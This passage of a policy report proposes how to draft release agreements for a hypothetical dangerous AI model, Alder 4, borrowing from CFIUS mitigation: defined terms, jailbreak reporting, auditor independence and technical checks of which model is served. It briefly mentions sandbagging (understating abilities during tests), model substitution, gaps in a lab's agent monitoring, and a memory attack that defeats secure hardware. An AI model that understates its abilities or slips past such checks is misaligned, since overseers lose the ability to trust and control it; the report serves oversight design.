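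| 6 | Alder repeats the agreed tests before it changes the weights, weakens a safeguard or adds a tool. | Head of engineering | A register of versions with their test results | The agency has five business days to object. Alder reverses an untested change within one day of finding it. |
| 7 | Alder reports every significant jailbreak. | Head of safeguards | Incident records and instructions for reproducing the method | Alder reports within one day and blocks the method within seven. If it can't, it restricts the affected function. |
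| 8 | Alder tests the model's hacking abilities only on isolated networks with live monitoring. | Head of evaluations | Network settings and connection records | Alder stops a test as soon as it detects an outside connection and reports it within one day. |
| 9 | Alder keeps the partner version available while the agreement lasts. | Head of partner access | Service records and notices to partners | Alder gives 90 days' notice of withdrawal or offers an equally capable replacement. |
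| 10 | The agency reviews the agreement after six months and decides whether to renew it after 12. | Named agency official | New tests of Alder 4 and of competing models | The terms on access and safeguards lapse if the agency does not renew them in writing. |

A stop order overrides term 9, but the agency has to specify which version to stop. A jailbreak of the public version's classifier wouldn't usually justify cutting off the partners, whose version has no such classifier. If somebody stole the weights, stopping either version would do little to contain the theft.

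Terms 2 and 3 would probably be the hardest to keep. As many as 5,000 people could use the less restricted version, with 50 users at each of 100 organizations. The partners don't sign the agreement, so Alder has to write the same duties into its contracts with them. Companies under CFIUS agreements do this with vendors that handle protected data, according to Ankura, a consultancy that monitors and audits compliance with them. A contract gives Alder the right to cut off a careless partner, but it gives the agency no direct power over that partner.

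### Vague definitions

CFIUS agreements often define important words broadly on purpose. Ankura's examples include "access", "affiliation", "communication" and the kinds of data a company must protect. Broad definitions stop a company from escaping its duties when its business changes. But they can also lead the company and the monitoring agency to read the same clause differently, or two departments of the company to apply it differently.

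The term "access," for example, can be defined too narrowly. An employee with a database password plainly has access, but an outsider may also gain it by exploiting weak security, receiving a file from someone allowed to open it, or picking up a printed copy. A company that counts only passwords might report full compliance while people email protected data to outsiders.

"Access" to a model could mean sending it requests, reading other users' conversations, training it further or copying its weights. Suppose one of Alder's partners builds a security product that passes customers' questions to the partner version. Those customers would receive the less restricted model's answers without having a login. Alder's agreement should define access as the ability to obtain the model's answers by any route, and treat the right to change or copy the weights separately.

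Ankura recommends that a company write a glossary explaining how it will apply each key term, use the same definitions in all its policies, and show them to the monitoring agency. If the agency doesn't object, a later disagreement is less likely but possible. Ankura sells compliance services, so it has an interest in recommending more of this work, but the advice is sensible for AI, where a drafter can keep a broad definition in the agreement and attach examples that both sides update.

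The glossary has to be ready before the model is released. Treasury officials told GAO that violations typically occur during initial implementation, while companies are still writing policies and fitting them into their work. An investor that makes mistakes in the first three months still has years to comply, but an AI developer may have released a successor model by then.

Companies also lose track of what they are supposed to protect. Ankura has seen this happen when a company never fully mapped where its sensitive data was, and when the data later spread to other systems. The same could happen to a model's weights, since engineers make backups, save earlier stages of training and compress the model to run it more cheaply. Term 5 therefore requires an inventory before the release and approval for each new copy. Until the inventory is complete, Alder should protect every system it reasonably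 believes holds a copy, as Ankura advises for sensitive data.

These problems can start well before anyone drafts an agreement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes an OpenAI governance proposal for setting out obligations without most of the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions those obligations depend on. The proposal was much more precise about preempting state laws. A drafter who works from a developer's proposal will probably have to write many of the missing definitions.

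### What counts as "the model"

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller set of examples, to change its behavior or improve it at a task. This changes the weights, so the developer can plausibly say the result is a different model. An agreement that covers only "Alder 4" might then not apply to a fine-tuned version called Alder 4.1.

Each simple definition of the model has a loophole or covers too much. A product name is easy to change. A digital fingerprint of the weights identifies one exact file, so changing a single number produces a new fingerprint. A definition based on descent would cover every model that Alder makes from these weights, including a small customer service model that can't find software flaws.

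Combining descent with a test works better. Alder's agreement could define the covered model as:

> Alder 4; any copy or compressed version of its weights; and any model that Alder makes by training those weights further or by training another model mainly on Alder 4's answers, unless that model finds fewer than 10 of the 100 flaws in the agreed test.

The parties could also disagree about the meaning of "mainly", although the test would settle many such cases. The threshold of ten is above the best public model's score of five, which leaves room for chance. Alder could understate a model's abilities during the test, deliberately or through poor preparation, so the agency should be able to run the test itself and should use the same tools that customers will have.

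Partners may want to fine-tune the partner version on their own code. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so term 6 should apply to the fine-tuned versions too. Alder could automatically run a shorter set of tests on each one and keep the weights on its own servers.

### What counts as a "significant" jailbreak

Anthropic promised in June to report significant jailbreaks without defining "significant". A developer could reasonably consider a jailbreak insignificant because it works only occasionally, while an official might worry that somebody will soon improve it.

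Alder's agreement could define a jailbreak as significant if it gets the public version to answer at least five of 50 secret test requests, or if it even once produces working attack code for a serious flaw in widely used software. The reporting period should start when an Alder employee reproduces the jailbreak, or two days after somebody tells Alder about it, whichever comes first. Without the second trigger, Alder could postpone its report by not investigating.

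The Amazon bypass of Fable 5 would have met the second part of this definition if the flaw was serious and the software widely used. Anthropic's point that weaker models could write the same code is relevant to how strongly the government should respond, but it is a poor reason not to inform officials. The threshold for reporting a jailbreak should therefore be low, and the threshold for suspending a model much higher.

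### How long CFIUS agreements last

Most CFIUS agreements have no end date, and CFIUS wants to be able to monitor its measures "for as long as needed". The CFIUS statute, *50 U.S.C. § 4565* (2018), requires the Treasury and the lead agency to review each agreement periodically and to end, phase out or amend it if the threat no longer requires the agreement. An agreement might become unnecessary if the foreign investor sells its stake or the company stops making the sensitive product.

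When GAO examined this process, the committee had not set a frequency or criteria for the reviews. Officials said they were unsure what evidence would justify ending an agreement, and requests to end one typically took many months.

The law firm Freshfields calls agreements that outlive their purpose "zombie" agreements. Its *After the mitigation boom* (2025) argues that they cost companies money and occupy officials who could be watching more serious risks. Freshfields advises investors who would benefit from fewer obligations, but the point about officials' time applies to any agency with limited staff.

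CFIUS ended 25 agreements in 2024 and 23 in 2025, about a tenth of the total each year. At that rate, the average agreement would last about ten years.

In *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy*, President Trump (2025) promised to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries. He added that agreements in general should consist of "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time".

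The policy's effect so far is hard to see. A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that terminations fell slightly in the year it took effect, although a preference about new agreements needn't lead officials to end old ones. CFIUS has cleared a smaller share of cases with mitigation, but Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) shows that most of the decline came before Trump returned to office, when the share fell from about 15 percent in 2023 to 8 percent in 2024. According to Gibson Dunn's *Risky Business* (2026), the new risk matrix is part of the same effort to avoid complex, open-ended agreements.

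Some AI terms would suit the memorandum's preference. Alder could finish moving its weights to more secure servers by a stated date, or give defenders 60 days with the partner version before the public release. But it would have to keep running a classifier for as long as the public version is available and dangerous.

### Whether the terms should expire

The case for expiry is stronger for models than for investments. Competitors may catch up with a model within months, and restrictions on it then mostly inconvenience honest customers. If every release added an agreement without an end date, the monitoring agency would soon spend much of its time on models that few people still use. A fixed end date also makes the government justify keeping the terms, whereas under CFIUS the company usually has to make the case for ending them. Freshfields advises companies to prepare a memo that matches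 each obligation with the original risk and shows how that risk has changed.

However, a model doesn't become less capable when a better one appears. If Alder 4 can still find serious flaws that nobody has fixed, it remains useful to criminals, and a thief would still want the weights. Alder might also put off expensive security work if it knew the duty would soon end. The agency could miss a renewal date because it was busy or because a lapse in funding had closed its offices.

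Homeland Security officials told GAO that they had amended a CFIUS agreement containing a sunset clause, which ends terms automatically on a set date, and had renewed the measures for risks that still concerned them. This is only one case, however, and the officials noticed in time that the measures were still needed.

A drafter can avoid choosing one date for everything by giving each term an ending that suits its purpose:

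- The limits on public and partner access lapse after 12 months unless the agency finds in writing that Alder 4 still adds substantially to what attackers can do.
- Weight security lasts until Alder has deleted every copy or the agency finds that models with similar abilities are freely available.
- The duty to keep records lasts two years longer than the other terms, so that investigators can look into a breach that comes to light late.
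- If a lapse in government funding prevents a review, the existing terms continue for up to 60 days after funding returns.

Alder should also be able to ask for an earlier change. Most CFIUS agreements contain a clause that allows amendment or termination when circumstances make an obligation unnecessary, according to Freshfields. Alder's version could require the agency to answer a request within 30 days and give reasons for any refusal. The agreement should state the risk that each term addresses, because the officials who review it a year later may not be the ones who negotiated it.

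### Clauses that bind future models

An AI agreement, like a CFIUS agreement, should bind Alder's successors in case Alder sells its business or licenses the weights to another company. It is harder to decide whether the agreement should also bind Alder 5, which doesn't exist yet and will probably be more capable.

If the agreement covers only Alder 4, Alder could release a more dangerous model a few months later without conditions. The two sides would also have to renegotiate the same definitions for every release. Anthropic's June 30 commitments cover future models, presumably for reasons like these.

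But nobody can do a proper risk analysis of a model that doesn't exist. Alder 5 might be dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology, which a classifier for attack code wouldn't address. Or it might be no better at finding flaws than the models already on the market by then. An open-ended promise about later models would break CFIUS's rule that conditions must address the transaction at hand. It could also leave Alder under stricter rules than a competitor with an equally capable model, only because Alder negotiated first.

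The agreement could instead set a procedure for future models. Alder would notify the agency 30 days before releasing any model that finds at least as many flaws as Alder 4 in the agreed test, and let the agency test that model for other dangers. If the two sides hadn't settled new terms by the release date, the Alder 4 terms would apply to the new model for up to 60 days. The agency would then have to reach a new agreement, use its legal power to block the model, or let the conditions lapse.

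## Choosing security officers, monitors and auditors

Alder's agreement assigns an employee to carry out nearly every term, and those employees work for executives who want to sell the model. The monitoring agency can't watch them every day. CFIUS deals with this problem by placing people in and around a company who owe duties to the government, even though the company pays them. Nearly all the agreements in GAO's small sample required designated personnel inside the company, but fewer than half required an outside monitor or auditor.

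### Nomination and approval

A mitigation agreement typically sets a deadline for the company to nominate its security officer and, if one is required, its security director. The monitoring agencies interview the candidates and decide whether to approve them. Energy Department officials have a script for interviewing security officers. Treasury officials told GAO that the qualifications depend on the transaction, so someone drafting an AI agreement need not copy the citizenship and clearance rules of earlier agreements.

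The company contracts with the monitor or auditor, and the government pays nothing. The agencies can examine a nominee's qualifications, reject the nominee and comment on its work plan. One agreement in the sample required an initial audit and let the agencies decide whether to require another each year.

| Overseer | Who chooses | Who pays | What the overseer usually sees | Who receives the reports |
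|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security officer | The company nominates, and the agencies interview and approve. | The company | Daily operations and compliance records | The agencies and company management |
| Security director | The company nominates, and the agencies interview and approve. | The company | Board papers and strategic decisions | The agencies and the board |
| Third-party monitor | The company nominates a firm, and the agencies may reject it. | The company | Systems, staff and controls, on a continuing basis | The agencies |
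| Third-party auditor | The company nominates a firm, and the agencies may reject it. | The company | Evidence from the audit period | The agencies |

CFIUS expects security officers and directors to stay in frequent contact with the agencies and to act as they reasonably believe US national security requires. They should not advise the company on anything that could conflict with their duties under the agreement, and they should promptly report any conflict between those duties and another position they hold at the company.

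Security officers should also be available to meet officials without other company representatives present, so that an officer who suspects a senior manager can speak freely. Drafters should put these meetings on a fixed schedule, because if officers request them only when something is wrong, the request itself alerts the company.

A security director is in a more awkward position than an officer. Directors usually owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and a vote to delay a profitable release could anger both. The company's charter should therefore say that this director may put the agreement first.

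### The vacant seat

Government approval of an appointee is of little use if the company can later remove them. In 2024 CFIUS resolved a case in which a company's majority shareholders had organized the removal of all its independent directors. This left the security director's seat empty and the board's government security committee defunct. CFIUS found that the company had breached its agreement by failing to ensure that someone could perform the oversight duties.

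The company paid $8.5 million in a settlement that also closed an investigation into whether it had improperly transferred intellectual property to third parties. CFIUS did not announce a finding on the alleged transfers, but a security director is supposed to notice decisions of that kind.

The agreement itself is not public, so it may already have restricted removals. Alder's agreement could include this clause:

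> Nobody may remove the security director, or reduce the director's pay or access, until the monitoring agency states in writing that it does not object. If the seat becomes vacant for any reason, the company shall notify the agency within one day, and an alternate whom the agency has already approved shall take the seat at once. While the seat is vacant, the board may not approve a release, a transfer of the weights or the weakening of a safeguard. The shareholders who control a majority of votes sign this agreement and shall not vote to defeat this clause.

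The shareholders have to sign because a company usually can't stop its owners from voting. Alder should also write the restriction into its charter, so it binds anyone who buys shares later. The freeze on decisions gives the owners an immediate reason to fill the seat, whereas a fine might arrive a year or more after the harm.

The company still needs a way to deal with an incompetent or dishonest director. It could suspend the director immediately for serious misconduct, as long as the alternate steps in and the agency rules on the removal within five business days. The security officer needs the same protection, since a manager can fire an employee without a shareholder vote.

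Other employees may notice a breach before any overseer does. Illinois's new AI law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must update the reporting employee monthly and send its officers and directors a quarterly summary. A release agreement could add the security officer and the monitor to the people who receive these reports.

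### Monitors who also give advice

*Third Party Monitors in CFIUS National Security Mitigation Agreements* (Cook, Levesque and Shahid, 2021) describes how a third-party monitor turns an agreement into a list of controls, including policies, training and technical systems. The monitor decides how often to review each control, from weekly to annually, then collects evidence and reports its findings. It can also investigate a suspected breach when the security officer shouldn't, or when the company refuses to.

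All three writers work for Ankura, which sells this service, and they present the monitor as an "honest broker" between the company and the government. They say the monitor also coaches the company's managers, supplies template policies and sometimes argues for the company's preferred outcome with the agencies. This help is valuable to a company that is new to such agreements, but a monitor that helped design a control has a reason to report that the control works.

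Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the same concern about AI audits, arguing that the objectivity of an evaluator that helped design what it is reviewing "deserves scrutiny". Alder could let its monitor give advice and hire a separate firm as auditor. The auditor should then examine the monitor's work too.

Cook and colleagues have the monitor coordinate with the security officer on which controls it will review each period. This is another weakness in the monitor's method, because it gives a careless company time to tidy its records. For a hosted model, the monitor should be able to sample the logs directly without telling anyone at the company which days it has chosen.

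Monitors are expensive, and Cook and colleagues don't recommend them for every case. They consider a monitor most useful when:

- the foreign buyer presents a relatively high risk;
- the company holds large amounts of sensitive data or technology, whose theft might do irreparable harm;
- its security and compliance program is immature; or
- the company is complex or spread over many places.

Model weights clearly meet the condition about theft, so an agreement for a dangerous model would usually justify a monitor even if the developer is well run. The writers also suggest that agreements specify the monitor's duties and required skills, as the State Department often does when it settles with defense exporters. Otherwise the two sides may disagree about the job after they have filled it.

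### When the company pays its own auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract may hesitate to fail it this year. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

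The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and studied 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent technicians to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, which suggests that the owners had been relying on lenient audits.

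The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Its auditors also had a simpler job than an AI auditor would. A technician can check a reading by putting a second probe in the chimney, but two competent people may disagree about whether a developer investigated a suspicious account properly. The large firms that work on CFIUS agreements may also have more reputation to lose than the trial's auditors did. Even so, the gap between 7 and 59 percent is too large for a drafter to dismiss. CFIUS's power to reject a nominee keeps out unsuitable firms but doesn't remove the cause, because the company still pays the firm it proposed.

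Alder's agreement could borrow most of the Gujarat design:

- The agency chooses the auditor from a list of qualified firms, at random if several are suitable.
- Alder pays a fixed fee in advance to an escrow agent, who releases it when the agency accepts that the report is complete, whatever the report concludes.
- The appointment lasts two years, and only the agency can end it early.
- The firm does no other work for Alder during the appointment or for two years afterward.
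- The agency repeats a random sample of the auditor's tests.

Few tests need repeating. If an auditor had falsified 20 of 200 test results, repeating 20 tests chosen at random would have nearly a 90% chance of exposing at least one false result. For duties that involve judgment, the agency could give a second firm the same sample of files and compare the conclusions.

Random assignment of auditors would work less well with a handful of developers than with hundreds of factories. There may be only two or three suitable audit firms, and one may already advise the developer. An auditor that moves between competitors also learns the secrets of each, so developers will reasonably want strict confidentiality terms. The fixed fee and the repeated tests don't require a large market, so a drafter should keep them even when there are few auditors to choose from.

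### An officer inside an AI developer

A security officer at a company near a military base can do much of the job with visitor lists and camera footage. Alder's officer would have to understand why a classifier's failure rate had risen, whether a compressed copy of the weights belonged in the inventory, and whether a new tool made the model more dangerous. The officer would also need enough standing to contradict the head of engineering shortly before a launch.

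Few people combine these abilities. Cook and colleagues think that even an ordinary CFIUS monitor usually has to be a team, with investigators, technical specialists and people who have run compliance programs. Alder could appoint one officer with a small staff, and the agency could interview the deputies as well as the officer.

| Overseer at Alder | Main skills | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
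| Security officer and staff | Model testing, computer security and compliance | Live safeguard records, the inventory of weights, the register of changes and all incident reports | Can hold a release or change for up to five days |
| Security director | Corporate governance and enough technical knowledge to question experts | Board papers, release plans and the officer's reports | Can put a held release before the full board and the agency |
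| Monitor | Investigation and technical testing | Read-only access to the same records, without advance notice | Can open an investigation and alert the agency |
| Auditor | Audit method and model evaluation | All evidence for the audit period, and a test account for each version | Can issue an adverse report that Alder may not edit |

Security officers, monitors and auditors don't need to copy the weights. A person who can see everything is an obvious target for a thief, and the security officer can learn most of what they need from records of where the copies are. When a test requires the weights, the overseer can run it on Alder's own servers.

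They do need original records, because a summary from the team under review could leave out the failures. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that outside researchers had found several gaps in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, after OpenAI gave them deep access to it.

The power to hold a release goes beyond the routine oversight and reporting that GAO describes. An AI officer needs this power because a launch can happen within hours and nobody can recall published weights. Under Alder's agreement, the chief executive could appeal a hold to the agency but could not overrule it. The hold would end after five days unless the agency extended it, so a mistaken officer could not block a product indefinitely. The power should not apply to changes that only tighten a safeguard.

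An officer who depends on Alder for a salary may still be reluctant to use this power. The agreement could require the officer to sign a short statement before each release, listing the checks the officer's staff completed and any unresolved doubts. An officer who kept quiet about a doubt would then have signed a statement that omitted it.

Recruitment could be the main practical obstacle. Many people with the right experience have worked for a frontier developer and may still own its shares. Excluding them all would leave very few candidates, so it makes more sense to have officers sell their holdings in the developer and its direct competitors. Citizenship rules would shrink the pool further, and they address the influence of foreign investors, which isn't a danger in most releases by American developers.

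The agency could also lend some of its evaluators to the officer's staff for a few months. This would relieve the shortage at one developer at a time, but the agency would have fewer people to check incoming reports.

### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

The largest American developers have already agreed to hire outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

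1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The original accord set no deadlines. Officials agreed on some with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on December 3, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by January 31, 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will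 hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards they could use in their audits. An auditor hired that early might help write the standards and later have to judge them. Six companies looking for the same scarce specialists within four weeks may also have to accept whoever is available.

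The accord's structure resembles CFIUS mitigation, except that an internal team replaces the security officer and a board committee replaces the security director. But the auditors report to the board committee, and no published term lets the government reject an auditor or requires a company to send the government the findings. The accord is voluntary. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

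An agency with legal authority could build on these arrangements without making a developer hire a second set of people. It could approve the auditor the company has already chosen, set a date for the first report, and require the auditor to send that report to the agency and the board at the same time. If Alder saw it first, its managers could press for softer wording.

### Annual audits in Illinois

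Illinois has gone further than the accord by requiring audits. Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and are responsible for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). California and New York do not require independent audits.

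The annual audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must examine the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls for complying. The auditor must also demonstrate competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety.

The act has stricter financial rules for auditors than the accord. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee may not depend on the results. These rules prevent a bonus for a favorable report, but the developer hires the auditor, so the auditor can still hope for another contract, as Gujarat's auditors could.

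The audit is also narrower than one under a release agreement would be. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says it covers compliance with the act's requirements for a developer's safety framework, so a developer that promised little in its framework could pass while selling a dangerous model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* says the auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied". Under that standard, an auditor could treat a serious failure as an exception in a generally good year. Alder's auditor should instead give a separate finding on each term of the agreement and describe every failure.

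A yearly audit may also come too late for a model that its developer replaces after six months. Alder could have its first audit 60 days after release, when early mistakes are most likely, and further audits every six months.

### Standards for auditors

Illinois expects auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Those standards developed in established fields such as financial reporting and don't specify how many jailbreak attempts make an adequate test. The White House Accord is less specific still. Desai notes that it doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

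Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from rules that favor accredited firms. The proposed remedies are still sensible. They include minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the auditor's quality. Reports should also state what the auditor left out, because readers may otherwise mistake a favorable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system.

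Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. Desai thinks neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. An agreement could require the audit team to include both, and require a named person from each group to sign the report.

The AICPA, a professional body for accountants, and the AI certification organization AIUC have announced a service that combines a SOC 2 examination, a common type of audit of a company's security and related controls, with AIUC-1 certification, which includes technical tests of AI agents. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter. Alder could use such a certificate as evidence of its general controls, but the auditor would still have to check the terms specific to the agreement, such as the inventory of weights and the list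 of partners. The model could also be updated several times between quarterly tests, so the certificate should identify the exact version the evaluators tested.

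## Verifying which model is running and who holds its weights

Testing a model before release does little good if the developer later serves a different one. The monitoring agency has to find out which model is answering requests and who holds copies of its weights. With an ordinary account, it sees only the model's answers, as customers do. It can learn a little from outside, but the stronger methods all require access to the developer's systems.

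### How the served model can differ from the tested one

Besides updating or fine-tuning a model after a test, a developer can change its behavior in less obvious ways:

- Compression, or quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory.
- New system instructions, the text a developer places before each conversation, change what the model does but leave the weights alone.
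- Serving settings, such as how long the model may reason before it answers, can make it much more or less capable.

Some changes are accidental. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a bug in its serving software that had gone unnoticed for weeks (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*). The bug kept the model from choosing its most likely next words, and Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English questions.

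Providers also change models deliberately. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls it "model substitution" when a provider covertly runs a different model from the one it advertises, usually to save money.

There is good evidence that some resellers sell one model under another's name. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that sell access to well-known models where the developers don't offer them. They bought access to eight models from each of three services, sent each model specially chosen questions, and compared the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 offerings, 11 failed the identity test. On two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 answered more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

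The researchers also tested their method on six services they had built, three honest and three that substituted a model. The method wrongly flagged an honest service 3 percent of the time and missed a substitution 5 percent of the time. An identity match is therefore strong evidence but not proof. The study doesn't show whether developers substitute models on their own services.

Defining a model only by its weights can overlook differences in how it is run. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test but scored about 37 percent on a medical exam, compared with 84 percent for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but turned off most of its reasoning to cut costs.

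The agency's register of approved versions should therefore list the numerical precision, system instructions, serving software, settings and tools as well as the weights. A developer under a release agreement may be tempted to cheat in the opposite way from a reseller, by serving a stronger, untested update or a version that refuses fewer requests.

### Comparing answers from outside

The agency can look for a substitution without the developer's help. It saves a large set of answers during the pre-release test, later sends the same questions to the public service, and calculates whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same model. It needs many answers because a model rarely responds the same way twice. This check costs little and doesn't require a copy of the weights.

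Identifying a model from its output text works well when an entirely different model has been substituted, but badly when the change is subtle, such as a compressed version of the same model. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell four models from their compressed versions, using 10,000 training samples from each version. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier was about 98 percent accurate at telling entirely different models apart.

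They also tried a statistical test on a service that mixed answers from an original model and a compressed copy. When the copy supplied only 20 percent of the answers, the test flagged the service no more often than it would have flagged one that used only the original. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a more sensitive test and applies it to three public services, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that this test can't reliably detect mild compression.

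A dishonest developer could also recognize the agency's questions and send only those to the tested model. The agency can make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts and questions that resemble normal traffic. Legitimate software changes can alter the answers slightly, so the agency should treat an unusual result as a reason to inspect rather than as a violation.

### Cryptographic fingerprints of weight files

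A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file. The same file always produces the same code, and nobody has a practical way to construct a different file that produces the same code. The agency can't learn anything useful about the weights from the code, so the developer can safely share it.

The procedure is simple:

1. The developer calculates the fingerprint of the finished weights and files it with the agency.
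2. Evaluators calculate the fingerprint of the copy they test and confirm that it matches.
3. After the release, an inspector calculates the fingerprint of the weights on a serving machine and compares it with the register.

Fingerprinting a one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second. A match proves that the file is identical to the approved weights, but not that the machine is using it. A developer could keep the approved weights on a disk for inspectors and load different weights into memory.

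Because any change to the weights produces a new fingerprint, the developer has to register each updated or compressed version separately.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation can connect a fingerprint to a running machine. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's operator can't normally read or alter it. Recent Intel processors and Nvidia AI chips offer this feature.

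When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software it is loading and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chipmaker, producing an attestation. The agency checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the approved software. To cover the model too, the approved software must calculate the weights' fingerprint as it loads them and refuse any weights that aren't on the register. Cai and colleagues add that outsiders need a way to verify both the serving software and the model's fingerprint, which is easier if the software is open source.

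A valid attestation shows which software one machine started. It doesn't show that the software is safe, or that the developer has no other machines serving customers without attestation. Customers' connections should therefore end inside an attested machine, so that their software can reject machines that aren't attested.

#### What it costs

Secure hardware used to slow models down noticeably, but the slowdown on new chips can be very small. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with confidential computing on and off. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5 percent of its speed on four Nvidia B200 chips and about 3 percent on eight. The slowdown was 30 to 40 percent with poorly configured software and 10 to 13 percent for training.

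Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures. They ran everything on a single machine with eight chips and did not measure traffic between machines, which a larger model might need.

Results for Nvidia's older H100 chip vary more. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 percent drop in text produced per second. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that customers waited roughly 21 to 30 percent longer. A developer could probably accept the slowdown on current chips, but might reasonably object to converting an older data center.

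#### What defeats it

Physical access is the main weakness. In 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech demonstrated an attack that extracts secret keys from a server using a device attached to its memory. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's chips, letting an attacker run AI work without that protection. Intel (2025) considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its technology's protections.

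*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the problem to the way current processors encrypt memory, which only new hardware can fix. It notes that machines in tightly guarded data centers are harder to attack. That security helps against outsiders, but under a release agreement the developer is the one being inspected, and it may own the data center. Attestation is more convincing if an independent cloud company runs the machines and controls physical access to them.

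#### Audits inside secure hardware

The same hardware could settle a practical dispute about testing. A developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and an agency doesn't want to reveal its secret test questions. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a procedure in three steps:

1. The developer and the auditor load the model, the test program and the questions into a trusted execution environment.
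2. The machine runs the tests there.
3. It signs the results and publishes them in a public registry, where users can check that the model they are using is the one that passed.

The researchers built a prototype and ran standard tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. An agency would still have to choose good tests, since the signature confirms only that the machine ran them on that model.

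### Re-running logged answers

If the developer keeps records of requests and answers, the agency can pick some at random and check whether the approved model would have produced those answers. The check runs on a trusted copy of the model on a separate server, which can stay inside the developer's building so that the weights never leave.

Repeating the request and comparing the two answers word for word doesn't verify which model is running, because the same model can give different answers. Computers round numbers during a calculation, and the rounding depends on the chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model received the same request 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 distinct answers.

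Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for this variation. A model writes one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives every possible token a score, and the software then adds random numbers to the scores and picks the highest. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them. The check works like this:

1. The developer's server records the request, the answer, the settings and the seed.
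2. The trusted copy reads the request and the answer together and calculates its own scores at each position.
3. The checking software adds the same random numbers and finds the token that the trusted copy would have picked.
4. If the logged token differs, the software measures how far its score fell short.
5. It averages these gaps and compares the result with the range for honest machines.

When the provider and the verifier run the same model, more than 98 percent of tokens match exactly, so a dishonest provider can change little of the output without being detected. Processing a finished answer is also three to five times faster than generating one.

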